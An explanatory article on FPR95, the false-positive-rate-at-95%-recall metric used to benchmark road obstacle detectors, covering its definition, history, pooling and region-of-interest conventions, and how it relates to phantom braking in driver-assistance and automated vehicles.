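# FPR95 as a safety metric for autonomous driving: false alarms and phantom braking

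## How a car looks for unexpected objects, and what phantom braking is

Researchers use FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", to compare road obstacle detectors, the programs that search a car's camera images for things on the road that do not belong there. It is the share of ordinary road pixels that a detector wrongly marks as obstacle when it is sensitive enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, so a lower value is better. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of such detectors, call it "more safety-relevant" than the other common pixel scores, presumably because a car that mistakes clear road for an obstacle may brake for nothing, which drivers call phantom braking. It is less clear how closely FPR95 is related to phantom braking, because there are many steps between classifying a pixel and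 applying the brakes.

### A class for every pixel

Before a car can steer by a camera image, a program has to work out which pixels are road. The standard technique is semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel to one class from a fixed list. Most networks in this field learn their classes from Cityscapes, a collection of hand-labelled street scenes, mostly from Germany. Its 19 classes include road, pavement, car, person, bicycle, vegetation and sky.

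For each pixel, the network computes 19 probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The list has no class for "something else", so a tyre, a fallen mattress or a deer has to be labelled as one of the 19. Part of the tyre may be labelled as car, since the training pictures are full of tyres on cars, and part as road. Labelling it as road is the more worrying error, because the software that plans the car's path then receives a map with clear road where the tyre lies.

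Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) observed in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, the paper behind one of the field's main benchmarks, that networks tend to be overconfident even on objects of a kind absent from their training. Shoeb and colleagues report the same problem. As a result, networks often don't produce the low, evenly spread probabilities that other software could treat as a warning. Longer lists of object classes help only partly, because lost cargo, wild animals and debris come in too many forms for anyone to collect examples of them all.

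Researchers call a pixel in-distribution if it belongs to one of the training classes, such as road, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none. They use the word "anomaly" in different ways. Shoeb and colleagues use it for an odd member of a known class, such as an unusual type of vehicle, and keep "OOD" for unknown categories, whereas Chan and colleagues use "anomaly" for unknown categories. Chan and colleagues also set a separate task on obstacles, meaning anything on the road that a car should not drive over, whether or not it belongs to a known class. The obstacles in their images are things like stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, which also belong to unknown categories.

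### From a score to a flag

An OOD detector gives every pixel an anomaly score instead of forcing it into one of the training classes. A higher score means that the pixel looks less like anything in those classes. Detectors can also score each point of a laser scan this way, as they do in the *DriveOSS* benchmark (2026), which includes scans of the street.

The most common way to compute the anomaly score, according to *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), is to take the ordinary segmentation network's probability for the winning class; the lower that probability, the higher the score. Another method uses the entropy of the 19 class probabilities, which rises as they spread out more evenly. Both methods inherit the overconfidence problem, since a tyre that the network labels as road with near-certainty gets a low score. Many newer detectors therefore add outlier exposure, an extra round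 of training in which researchers paste objects from unrelated photo collections into street scenes and teach the network to give them high scores. Shoeb and colleagues worry that a network may learn the pasted objects too well and do worse on new obstacles.

Other methods identify the road first and need no examples of obstacles. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to outline the road, then inverts the model's confidence so that confidently recognised road scores near 0 and everything else near 1. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) fits a polygon to the road and treats gaps along it, such as one left by a tyre, as candidate obstacles.

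A score is not yet a decision. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every pixel whose score lies above it.

A car approaches a tyre lying in its lane beside the shadow of a tree. Both are dark patches on grey asphalt, but only the tyre is an obstacle. Under the labelling rules of Chan and colleagues, the shadow is "not obstacle", as is any stretch of road that merely looks different from the rest. Flagging the tyre is a hit (a true positive), and failing to flag it is a miss (a false negative). Flagging the shadow is a false alarm (a false positive), and leaving it unflagged is a correct pass (a true negative).

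As an invented example, the tyre's tread might score 0.9, its sidewall 0.6 and its blurred outer edge 0.4. The dark middle of the shadow might score 0.5, its soft fringe 0.3 and plain asphalt 0.1.

| Threshold | What happens to the tyre | What happens to the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Tread flagged, the rest missed | Passes |
| 0.55 | Tread and sidewall flagged, edge missed | Passes |
| 0.35 | All flagged | Middle flagged |
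| 0.20 | All flagged | All flagged |

The middle of the shadow scores higher than the edge of the tyre, so any threshold low enough to catch the whole tyre also flags part of the shadow. A better detector would separate the scores of obstacles and road, whereas changing the threshold only reduces misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse. FPR95 sets the threshold just low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels and measures what share of the road pixels is wrongly flagged as a result.

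In real images, scores can be higher in one region than in another. According to *OoDDINO* (2025), a single threshold for the whole image then either causes false alarms in the background or misses parts of the object. *OoDDINO* instead sets separate thresholds for the areas around suspected objects and for the background.

The trade-off between misses and false alarms applies to a car's decision to brake as well as to individual pixels. *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) applies signal detection theory, a general account of telling signals from noise, to an automated car approaching a zebra crossing. The car can brake for a pedestrian, brake when nobody is there, fail to brake for a pedestrian, or correctly drive on. The paper compares two hypothetical cars that no manufacturer would want. They have equally good sensors and differ only in their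 threshold for braking. The car with the low threshold misses 1% of pedestrians and stops at 75% of empty crossings, while the car with the high threshold misses 75% of pedestrians and stops at 1% of empty crossings.

### Three systems that can brake without the driver

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a last resort. When sensors detect that a crash is imminent, the system applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too weakly, as described in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. This rule, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes AEB compulsory. The text of the standard in the online federal code, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines AEB in terms of collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users",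 but it requires braking only for a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian, so a car could meet these requirements without being able to recognise a tyre.

Adaptive cruise control is a convenience feature that works the engine and brakes to keep a gap, chosen by the driver, to the vehicle in front. It operates only while the driver has it switched on, and it may slow the car many times in one journey, mostly gently. Engineers call the combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering Level 2 driver assistance. In a letter to the carmaker Tesla, NHTSA (2022) defined Level 2 as a feature that can control steering and speed at the same time. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and so was Full Self-Driving Beta, whose users Nordhoff (2024) interviewed in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving Beta required drivers to watch the road constantly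 and be ready to step in.

A fully automated driving system, as in a robotaxi, does all the driving, including watching the road. An OOD detector would matter most here, because there is no driver to notice the tyre and the system has to find it. There are also fewer checks on a false alarm, since a passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't press the accelerator when the car slows for no reason, as a driver using cruise control can.

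### What counts as phantom braking

Phantom braking is braking by an automated system when nothing ahead requires it. Berge and colleagues describe it as sudden, unexpected slowing that typically occurs when sensors or software misinterpret the traffic situation.

Narrower definitions of the term conflict. NHTSA (2026), in closing an investigation of Tesla cars, applied it to unrequested slowing under cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and called this "separate and distinct" from AEB. A driving-simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, instead uses it for the AEB system triggering in error, which regulators call a false activation. Drivers also mix the two. One Tesla user whom Nordhoff interviewed described a sudden stop as an automatic emergency brake and added that people call it phantom braking. The distinction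 hardly matters to the driver behind, and the broad sense is more useful as long as it stays clear which system braked.

A real object ahead doesn't always call for braking. Berge and colleagues give the example of a plastic bag blowing across the road. By the labelling rules of Chan and colleagues, a detector that flags the bag's pixels on the road is correct, but a car that stops hard for the bag has braked without need. Counting wrongly flagged pixels is therefore different from counting unnecessary stops. A correct flag can lead to phantom braking, and a false one may lead to no braking, for instance if a shadow's pixels cross the threshold in one video frame and drop below it in the next.

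Some phantom braking is unrelated to anomaly scores. In *Exploring the challenges faced by Dutch truck drivers*, a survey on vehicle technology, one driver complained that adaptive cruise control reacts to viaducts and traffic signs and then makes an emergency stop "out of nowhere". *Phantom braking in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Moscoso, Foss and Jenssen, 2021) surveyed drivers in Norway, who most often linked phantom braking to the shape of the road, oncoming traffic, and structures beside or across the road. Some also mentioned out-of-date map data that clashed with the actual traffic rules, a problem that a better obstacle detector would not fix.

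### Why a needless stop is a hazard

Braking suddenly for a false alarm can injure the people in the car and cause a collision with the vehicle behind. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) acknowledges these risks, although its safety calculation treats false braking as only an annoyance to the driver. The paper suggests estimating the harm from the distance to other traffic, how that traffic brakes, and the speed of any impact. By that method, the same false alarm would do little harm on an empty road and possibly a great deal in dense traffic. NHTSA gives rear-end crashes as its reason for concern about false activations.

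The driver behind gets no warning of phantom braking before the brake lights come on, because there is no queue forming or pedestrian stepping out. The simulator study of AEB errors recreated this situation. The system mistook a car moving into a turning lane for a stationary object in its own path, and it braked with a truck close behind in the mirror.

Berge and colleagues studied the same moment from a bicycle. In a virtual-reality simulator, one of them cycled behind an automated car at nearly 30 km/h and began to slow 1.0 to 1.6 seconds after the car did, having travelled about 8 to 13 metres in that time. The rider stopped whenever the car stopped, with or without a pedestrian at the crossing, and rode on when the car wrongly failed to stop. One rider, who was also an author, is weak evidence about cyclists in general, but the distances suggest how small the safety margin is.

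Motorcyclists are just as exposed, and at higher speed. *AEB / Lane Support Motorcyclist*, from the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP, describes them as particularly vulnerable among road users. webBikeWorld reported that when the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted cameras to the motorcycles of 100 volunteers, the most common incident during ordinary riding was a rider hitting, or nearly hitting, the rear of the vehicle in front. When a car brakes without a visible cause, riders behind it lose some of the warning they rely on.

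Phantom braking can also make drivers stop using the system for weeks afterward. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a similar reaction to alarms in other workplaces, called the cry wolf phenomenon. Designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so most of the alarms are false, and operators come to trust the system less, respond more slowly, or stop responding. Nordhoff's interviewees feared that harsh braking for no reason would get them hit from behind, and one did not use the system for about a month after it stopped suddenly on an interstate in perfect weather. Nordhoff recruited these drivers through Tesla forums and social media, so the interviews show that some people switch the system off, but not how many.

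Drivers can choose not to use cruise control, but they may not be able to switch off AEB. The US standard for AEB, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, forbids manufacturers, with a few exceptions, from fitting a control that would lower the system's performance below the required level. Drivers who no longer trust AEB will therefore generally have to keep it on. NHTSA cites consumer acceptance, as well as safety, among its reasons for testing for false activations.

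## How FPR95 is defined and computed

Computing FPR95 takes two facts about every pixel in a set of test images: the detector's anomaly score, and a human annotator's label marking the pixel as road or obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues define the metric as

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{95} = \min_{\delta \in \mathbb{R}} \left\{ \frac{|\hat{Y}_1(\delta) \cap Y_0|}{|Y_0|} \;:\; \mathrm{recall}(\delta) \ge 0.95 \right\}$$

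Here $\delta$ is the threshold, which can be any real number. $Y_0$ is the set of pixels labeled "road", and $Y_1$, which appears inside the recall, is the set labeled "obstacle". The hat denotes the detector's output, so $\hat{Y}_1(\delta)$ is the set of pixels that the detector flags because they score above $\delta$. The vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a set, and $\cap$ denotes the pixels that belong to both sets. The fraction is therefore the number of flagged road pixels divided by the number of all road pixels, which is the false positive rate.

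Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the fraction of obstacle pixels that are classified as obstacle, $|\hat{Y}_1(\delta) \cap Y_1| / |Y_1|$. The condition after the colon limits the thresholds to those that catch at least 95% of the obstacle pixels, and "min" takes the lowest false positive rate among them.

Finding that minimum is easy, because raising the threshold can only remove flags and so never increases the false positive rate. The best permitted threshold is the highest one that still catches 95% of the obstacle pixels. A program can find it in four steps:

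1. Collect the scores from all the test images into two lists, one for obstacle pixels and one for road pixels.
2. Sort the obstacle scores from highest to lowest.
3. Go 95% of the way down that list, rounding up to a whole pixel, and put the threshold just below the score at that position.
4. Count the road pixels that score above the threshold and divide by the total number of road pixels.

*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) instead sets the threshold where the true positive rate is exactly 95%, but such a point may not exist. Out of 30 obstacle pixels, a detector can catch 28 (93.3%) or 29 (96.7%). The first definition requires at least 95%, so its threshold is the one that catches 29. With millions of pixels the difference is negligible, unless many of them have the same score.

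### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 20 obstacle pixels and 1,000 road pixels. Since 95% of 20 is 19, the detector may miss one obstacle pixel, and the threshold is the 19th-highest obstacle score. If that score is 0.40 and 12 road pixels score higher, FPR95 is 12 out of 1,000, or 1.2%.

Now suppose this one pixel, perhaps on the blurred edge of a tyre, scores 0.10 instead, while the remaining obstacle pixel still scores 0.05 and nothing else changes. The threshold has to drop to just below 0.10. If 300 road pixels score above 0.10, changing the score of one pixel out of 1,020 has raised FPR95 to 30%, 25 times its previous value.

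The 18 best obstacle pixels could all have risen to 0.99, and the worst, which the detector is allowed to miss, could have fallen to zero, without changing FPR95. The metric depends on how many road pixels score higher than the lowest-scoring obstacle pixels that the detector still has to catch.

In a real test set, a single pixel has almost no effect on FPR95. *Fishyscapes* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that includes street scenes with pasted-in dogs, sofas and other objects. These scenes contain about 45 million anomalous pixels, so a detector could miss more than two million of them and still detect 95%. But a detector tends to miss pixels in groups, because if it gives one part of a small grey brick a low score, it will probably do the same for the rest.

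### One point on a curve

FPR95 describes a detector at a single threshold, while the two other common scores cover every threshold. The first comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the point on this curve where the true positive rate reaches 95%.

The area under the whole curve is the AUROC. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

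In the worked example, lowering the score of the pixel on the edge of the tyre from 0.40 to 0.10 changes FPR95 much more than AUROC. At 0.40, the pixel scored higher than 988 of the 1,000 road pixels, and at 0.10 it scored higher than 700. This raises FPR95 by 28.8 percentage points but lowers the AUROC by only a twentieth of that, or 1.4 points, because the pixel is one of 20 obstacle pixels.

The second whole-curve score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which many papers call average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are obstacle. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPRC depends on how rare obstacles are, and a detector that guesses scores roughly the share of obstacle pixels in the data. In the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues, 0.12% of pixels are obstacle and 39.08% are road, so guessing would score about 0.3% on those two classes. They use the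 AUPRC as their main pixel score because of this imbalance.

Blum and colleagues also rank detectors by average precision. They consider metrics based on the ROC curve unsuitable for such unbalanced data, but they also report FPR95, which is a point on that curve. FPR95 has the weakness they object to, since doubling the amount of road in a test set, with the same distribution of scores, would double the number of false alarms but leave FPR95 unchanged.

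FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring obstacle pixels and the AUPRC mostly doesn't, so one can improve while the other gets worse. Rai and colleagues tried several ways of turning one trained network's output into anomaly scores. On the 100 real street photographs that Fishyscapes provides for validation, adding one more rescaling step improved the AUPRC from 69.4% to 70.8% but raised FPR95 from 9.5% to 32.7%. They also trained the network twice, using a different random set of 300 images as examples of unknown objects each time. The AUPRC hardly changed (69.4% and 69.2%), but FPR95 was 9.5% in one case and 13.5% in the other. With only 100 photographs, a few difficult objects may account for some of these differences.

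The most extreme case, in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, is a detector called LR. On LostAndFound, a collection of German street scenes with small objects on the road, its FPR95 was 100%, the worst possible value. Yet of the 16 detectors tested, it had the second-highest AUPRC, at 83.7%, and was the best at finding whole obstacles, as measured by a score that counts connected groups of pixels.

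The likely explanation is tied scores. If a detector gives the lowest possible score to every pixel outside the objects it has found, and those objects contain less than 95% of the obstacle pixels, then the only threshold that catches 95% of them flags the entire road. LR had an FPR95 of 0.2% on the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues. Neither number describes how the detector would behave in a car, where engineers could choose a threshold that catches somewhat fewer obstacle pixels.

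FPR95 and the object-level scores can come from different thresholds, even within one benchmark. By default, Chan and colleagues outline obstacles at the threshold that best balances precision and recall. A detector's low FPR95 and its count of obstacles found may therefore come from two thresholds that a car could not use at the same time.

### Pooling the pixels or averaging the images

The calculation starts by pooling the pixels of all the test images. Shoeb and colleagues pool rather than average a separate FPR95 for each image, because pooling reduces the influence of variation between images and reflects how well a detector works on the dataset as a whole.

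Pooling pixels across images can give a very different FPR95 from averaging the per-image values. Suppose one image shows a crate close to the car, covering 980 pixels, all of which score higher than any road pixel in the test set. A second image shows a distant brick covering 20 pixels, with scores so low that catching 19 of them would mean flagging 40% of the road in that image. Pooling gives 1,000 obstacle pixels, of which the detector must catch 950. The crate alone supplies enough, so FPR95 is 0% even though the detector misses the brick entirely. Averaging the per-image values of 0% and 40% gives 20%.

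Pooling therefore favours large objects. A detector that finds 95% of obstacle pixels could still miss more than 5% of obstacles, including every distant brick in the test set. Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that pixel-level scores can be biased against small obstacles, so they also report scores for whole obstacles.

Averaging has a different fault because it gives each image its own threshold, chosen with knowledge of where the obstacle is. In a car, the threshold, or a rule for setting it, must be chosen in advance. If rain raises the scores of the whole road in one image, that image's own threshold can rise to compensate, whereas with a pooled threshold the wet road adds false alarms, as it might in a real car with a fixed threshold. Pooling can also include images of clear road, where a false alarm could lead to phantom braking. Averaging can't, because FPR95 can't be computed for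 a single image with no obstacle pixels to determine the threshold.

### Which class counts as positive

In road benchmarks, obstacles are the positive class, so a false positive is a false alarm. In other research on OOD detection, "false positive" can mean the opposite error, a missed detection.

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) presented ODIN, a detector that judges whether a whole image belongs to any of the classes a network has learned. They treated familiar, in-distribution images as positive and unfamiliar ones as negative, so a false positive was an unfamiliar image that the detector accepted as familiar. In one test, ODIN reduced the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. On a road, that would be a large reduction in missed hazards. The false alarm rate would stay at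 5%, because in this version of the metric the detector must accept 95% of familiar images.

The worked example can be scored with either class as positive. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 road pixels score above 0.25. A threshold of 0.25 then classifies the other 950 as road, which meets the required 95% if road is the positive class.

| | Obstacle is positive (road benchmarks) | Road is positive (ODIN's convention) |
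|---|---|---|
| What the 95% requires | Flag 19 of 20 obstacle pixels | Pass 950 of 1,000 road pixels |
| What a false positive is | Road flagged as obstacle | Obstacle passed as road |
| FPR95 when the 19th obstacle score is 0.40 | 1.2% | 5% |
| FPR95 when it falls to 0.10 | 30% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the false positives are the obstacle pixels that score below 0.25. The first case has one and the second has two.

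The two conventions can be compared on a real system in the same way, since ODIN's FPR95 is the share of anomalies that a detector misses when 5% of normal data raise a false alarm. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) looks for unusual events in vehicle data and treats anomalies as positive. One of the methods it tests has an FPR95 of 52.8%. The same method catches 52.9% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate, so its FPR95 under ODIN's convention would be 47.1%. The two values are close enough that a reader who mixed up the conventions would probably not notice.

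*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) reports that papers on OOD detection cite one another but switch between the two versions of FPR95 without explanation. It proposes the name FPR95-ID when in-distribution data are positive and FPR95-OOD when unknown objects are. Road benchmarks use the second version but generally call it FPR95.

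The AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the scores doesn't change it. The AUPRC does change, so they reported it twice, once with each class as positive.

### Where the metric and the 95% came from

FPR95 originated in research on image matching, not in work on cars or OOD detection. In *Learning Local Image Descriptors* (2007), Winder and Brown compared ways of telling whether small patches from two photographs show the same physical point. They tested each method on 50,000 matching and 50,000 non-matching pairs of patches from pictures of Notre Dame. They tuned the methods to maximise the area under the ROC curve, but reported the percentage of false matches when a method finds 95% of the correct ones. They gave no reason for choosing 95%.

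Ten years later, *Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors* (2017) called FPR95 "the standard metric in previous works" and again used equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. But according to *Working hard to know your neighbor's margins* (2017), a bug in the evaluation code had led some papers to report the false discovery rate, the share of accepted matches that are wrong, instead of FPR95.

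That error is easy to overlook when there are equal numbers of matches and non-matches, because a false positive rate of 10% then corresponds to a false discovery rate of about 9.5%. It would be much larger on a road, where obstacles are rare. In the worked example, FPR95 is 1.2%, but 12 of the 31 flagged pixels are road, so the false discovery rate is 39%.

*Revisiting Binary Local Image Description for Resource Limited Devices* (2021) raises the same concern about imbalance in image matching. It accepts FPR95 for checking pairs of patches, but describes it as "far from the optimal operation point" for matching whole images, where there are many negatives and false positives are harmful. Both conditions also hold for road pixels. However, missing an obstacle is much worse than missing a match between two photographs, which is a reason to accept more false alarms in driving.

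In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed standard tests for OOD detection that used AUROC and AUPRC but not FPR95. The following year, Liang and colleagues added the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, without explaining why they chose 95%. They also set the threshold of their detector, ODIN, at a 95% true positive rate and chose its other settings to minimize the false positive rate at that point on held-out images.

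Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, made unknown examples the positive class, as road benchmarks do now. They credited the metric partly to research on patch matching and wrote it as FPRN, where N can be any percentage. They used one strict threshold because it allows clear comparisons between strong detectors, and they added that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be valuable in practice. Both points would apply equally well to 90% or 99%. They used 95% for images and 90% for text, which suggests they saw the number as adjustable.

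In 2019, Blum and colleagues brought the metric to street scenes, reporting it alongside average precision because the number of false positives at high recall "is also relevant for safety-critical applications". They wrote that an earlier paper had also used it, but the paper they cited, by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), did not. Later that year, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* recommended the AUROC, the AUPRC and the false positive rate at a chosen recall for its own street-scene benchmark.

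Chan and colleagues included FPR95 in their 2021 benchmark "to consider the safety point of view". They described it as the false positives needed to reach "the desired true positive rate", but did not explain why that rate should be 95%. They also warned that people might mistake the benchmark for a safety guarantee, and said it cannot certify a system as fit for real roads.

The formula for FPR95 stayed the same, but a given percentage came to mean far more false alarms per true detection as the ratio of negatives to positives grew. Winder and Brown's patch tests had one non-match for every match. Hendrycks and colleagues used five familiar examples for every unknown one, and the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues have more than 300 road pixels for every obstacle pixel.

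Later papers made stronger claims for the metric. In 2023, Rai and colleagues called it "an important criterion for safety-critical applications", and in 2025 Shoeb and colleagues described it as more safety-relevant than the AUPRC. *OoDDINO* presented lower FPR95 as its most notable achievement. For example, it reduced an existing detector's FPR95 from 11.7% to 7.8% on the anomaly images of Chan and colleagues. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) lists FPR95 and average precision as the primary metrics of the standard road benchmarks, which compute both only on selected parts of the image.

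Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, call FPR95 "a critical safety metric for autonomous driving" because it measures false alarms at high recall. The value can depend heavily on the test images: their detector had an FPR95 of 0.07% on the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues but 11.58% on the Fishyscapes street photographs. Mu and colleagues note that their detector relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles common in those photographs. Low scores on such obstacles could lower the threshold and so explain the higher FPR95.

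None of these papers gives a reason for choosing 95% in particular. Their safety argument is that a detector should catch most of an obstacle without raising many false alarms, which supports a high target but not a specific number. The exact target can greatly change the false positive rate. With a target of 90%, the detector in the worked example would have to catch only 18 of the 20 obstacle pixels, so it could miss the pixel that fell from 0.40 to 0.10. The false positive rate would then be at most 1.2% in both cases, instead of rising to 30% in the second.

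## Which road pixels count, and why detectors flag them

FPR95 is a share of "ordinary" pixels, so it depends on which pixels a benchmark's makers put in that group. Some count only the road, and others count nearly the whole picture. On the same collection of images, one detector scored 1.8% when only the road counted and 70% when everything did.

### Road only, or the whole scene

The region of interest is the part of an image where a benchmark scores predictions. Benchmark makers label everything outside it "void" or "ignore", and errors there don't affect a detector's score.

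For road obstacles, the convention of scoring only the road goes back to the LostAndFound images. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) filmed pallets, balls, toy cars and other lost objects from a moving car and annotated 2,104 frames from 112 video sequences. They outlined the obstacles finely and the free space (the drivable area ahead) coarsely. Their false positive rate was the number of falsely detected pixels divided by the number of free-space pixels, so it excluded buildings and sky.

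*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes the free space as a quadrilateral that starts at the tip of the logo on the car's bonnet and doesn't follow the actual edges of the drivable area. As a result, false alarms on road outside the quadrilateral don't count, and an alarm on any kerb inside it counts as an alarm on the road.

RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues' set of 327 obstacle images, follows the same convention with more careful outlines. Every obstacle lies on the road with road pixels around it, and everything beyond the road is void. They keep the test labels private, so researchers submit predictions for scoring. LostAndFound's labels are public, which makes it easier to tune a detector to them, deliberately or not.

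RoadAnomaly21, the companion set of 100 images from the web, covers the whole scene, and an unknown object, such as an animal or a strange vehicle, may appear anywhere in it. Whatever fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes counts as "not anomaly", so a detector can produce false positives on sky, buildings and parked cars as well as on road. Only ambiguous regions and things of little interest, such as mountains, water in the background and street lights, are void. An FPR95 from RoadAnomaly21 therefore isn't a false alarm rate for the road, although papers often print it beside a road-only figure.

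Besides images with pasted-in objects such as dogs and sofas, Fishyscapes includes real photographs from LostAndFound. Its creators relabeled these photographs, according to the download page for the *Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set* (2019). The new labels separate unexpected objects, things that belong to a Cityscapes class, and void, so most of each image counts in the scoring. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) then narrowed the scoring back to the drivable area to test road obstacle detection, so both rules are in use for the same street scenes.

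### Odd-looking road is still road

A pixel's class, not its appearance, determines whether it counts as in-distribution. Chan and colleagues treat a car in a novel colour as an ordinary car, and an odd-looking patch of road, such as the tree's shadow beside the tyre, as "not obstacle". RoadObstacle21 includes clean, dirty and snowy roads, and a detector that flags a harmless patch of snow there is wrong.

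This is the right rule for studying needless braking, since a car shouldn't stop for a tar repair. But it is hard for detectors to follow, because a network that learned what roads look like from German city streets may give snow on a country lane as high an anomaly score as a lost suitcase.

Whether something is an obstacle or a strange patch of road can also be a matter of judgement. Pinggera and colleagues treated some objects less than 5 cm high, such as a flat piece of wood, as harmless and left them out of their results. Chan and colleagues label every object visibly surrounded by drivable road as an obstacle. Flagging a thin board could therefore improve a detector's score on the second benchmark but not on the first.

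### One detector under both rules

The contrast between 1.8% and 70% comes from *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, in which de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues made an existing detector fast enough for a car's computer. PixOOD learns only from known classes and needs no examples of unknown objects. It cuts an image into small square patches and compares each patch with every Cityscapes class in two ways: how strongly a small classifier assigns the patch to the class, and how far the patch lies from the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes of that class. From these two numbers it computes a ratio $r_c$ that is high for patches typical of class $c$. The anomaly score is

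$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c(r_c)$$

where $F_c(r_c)$ is the share of known patches of class $c$ whose ratio is no higher. A patch that is more typical than 70% of known building patches scores at most 0.3. To score close to 1, a patch has to be a poor example of every class.

De Martino and colleagues tested two versions, built on two generations of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They scored both on LostAndFound by the usual road-only rule, then removed all "ignore" labels and scored the full frame.

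| Version | FPR95, road only | AP, road only | FPR95, full frame | AP, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1.81% | 87.46% | 70.49% | 0.20% |
| DINOv3 | 14.61% | 78.86% | 62.11% | 0.31% |

On the full frame, DINOv2 and DINOv3 both have an average precision barely above the 0.12% or so that guessing would give. DINOv2 has far fewer false alarms than DINOv3 on the road, but more on the full frame.

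The 95% requirement applies only to obstacle pixels, which are the same under both rules, so the threshold should be the same too. The false alarms on the road don't change, and all the extra ones are outside it. Chan and colleagues report that the labelled road covers about 15% of the image. For the overall rate to reach 70.49%, the DINOv2 version must flag about 83% of the pixels outside that region, and the DINOv3 version about 71%.

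De Martino and colleagues conclude that the road-only score is optimistic, because a detector in a car has to process the entire image. They recommend full-frame tests such as OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway images with obstacles added by augmented reality. After training on railway scenes, the best version of the detector had an FPR95 of 29.8% on this set at the highest resolution. When they shrank the images to 640 pixels across, the size at which the detector ran at 75 images per second on the embedded computer, FPR95 rose to 37.4% for DINOv2 and 56.4% for DINOv3. The road-only figure of 1.81% came from LostAndFound images at their full width of 2,048 pixels, so it also doesn't show how the detector performs at that speed.

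### Ignoring alarms beside the road

An engineer might reply that alarms beside the road are harmless, because a car that can locate the road can discard a flag on a hedge or a cloud before it reaches the braking software. On this view, the road-only score is the relevant one, and the full-frame score mostly counts alarms that the car would discard.

The reply holds for benchmarks, where a person has outlined the road. In a car, as Shoeb and colleagues point out, the outline often comes from an auxiliary network that segments the drivable area, and that network can also make mistakes.

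If the road outline is too wide, some of the discarded alarms come back. In a road region of 100,000 pixels, the DINOv2 version would flag 1.81%, or 1,810. If the outline spilled over the kerb by 2,000 pixels, an error of 2%, and the detector flagged those pixels at its average rate outside the road, 83%, it would add 1,660 false alarms. That would nearly double the number of false alarms and raise the false positive rate from 1.8% to 3.4%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the detector may flag pixels near the kerb at a different rate from the average outside the road.

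If the auxiliary network outlines too little of the road, the car may ignore a real obstacle. For example, a network that labels a tyre in the lane as "car" leaves a tyre-shaped hole in the outline, and a program that keeps only the alarms inside the outline would discard the correct alarm. Filling holes in the outline solves this for a tyre in the middle of the lane, but less easily for one at the edge, where the gap may look like a bend in the kerb.

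Pinggera and colleagues found that obstacle detection can depend heavily on a separate estimate of the road. One method they compared, Stixels, fits a model of the ground's shape and detects things that stand up from it. It did well enough on their training scenes, but the test scenes had more uneven roads. The ground model failed on these, and the false positive rate rose beyond the range of their chart. Errors in the road's estimated height had caused false alarms, just as errors in its outline can.

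Neither score describes a complete system, because the road-only FPR95 is calculated as if the car had a perfect outline of the road, and the full-frame FPR95 as if it had none. A car's false-positive rate would fall somewhere in between, depending on errors in its outline that the obstacle benchmarks don't measure.

### What the LostAndFound labels cover

The 70% is also open to question because two papers describe LostAndFound's annotations differently. De Martino and colleagues write that they chose the dataset for the full-frame test because it has complete pixel-level annotations for all objects, but Chan and colleagues write that it has annotations only for the anomalies and the road surface.

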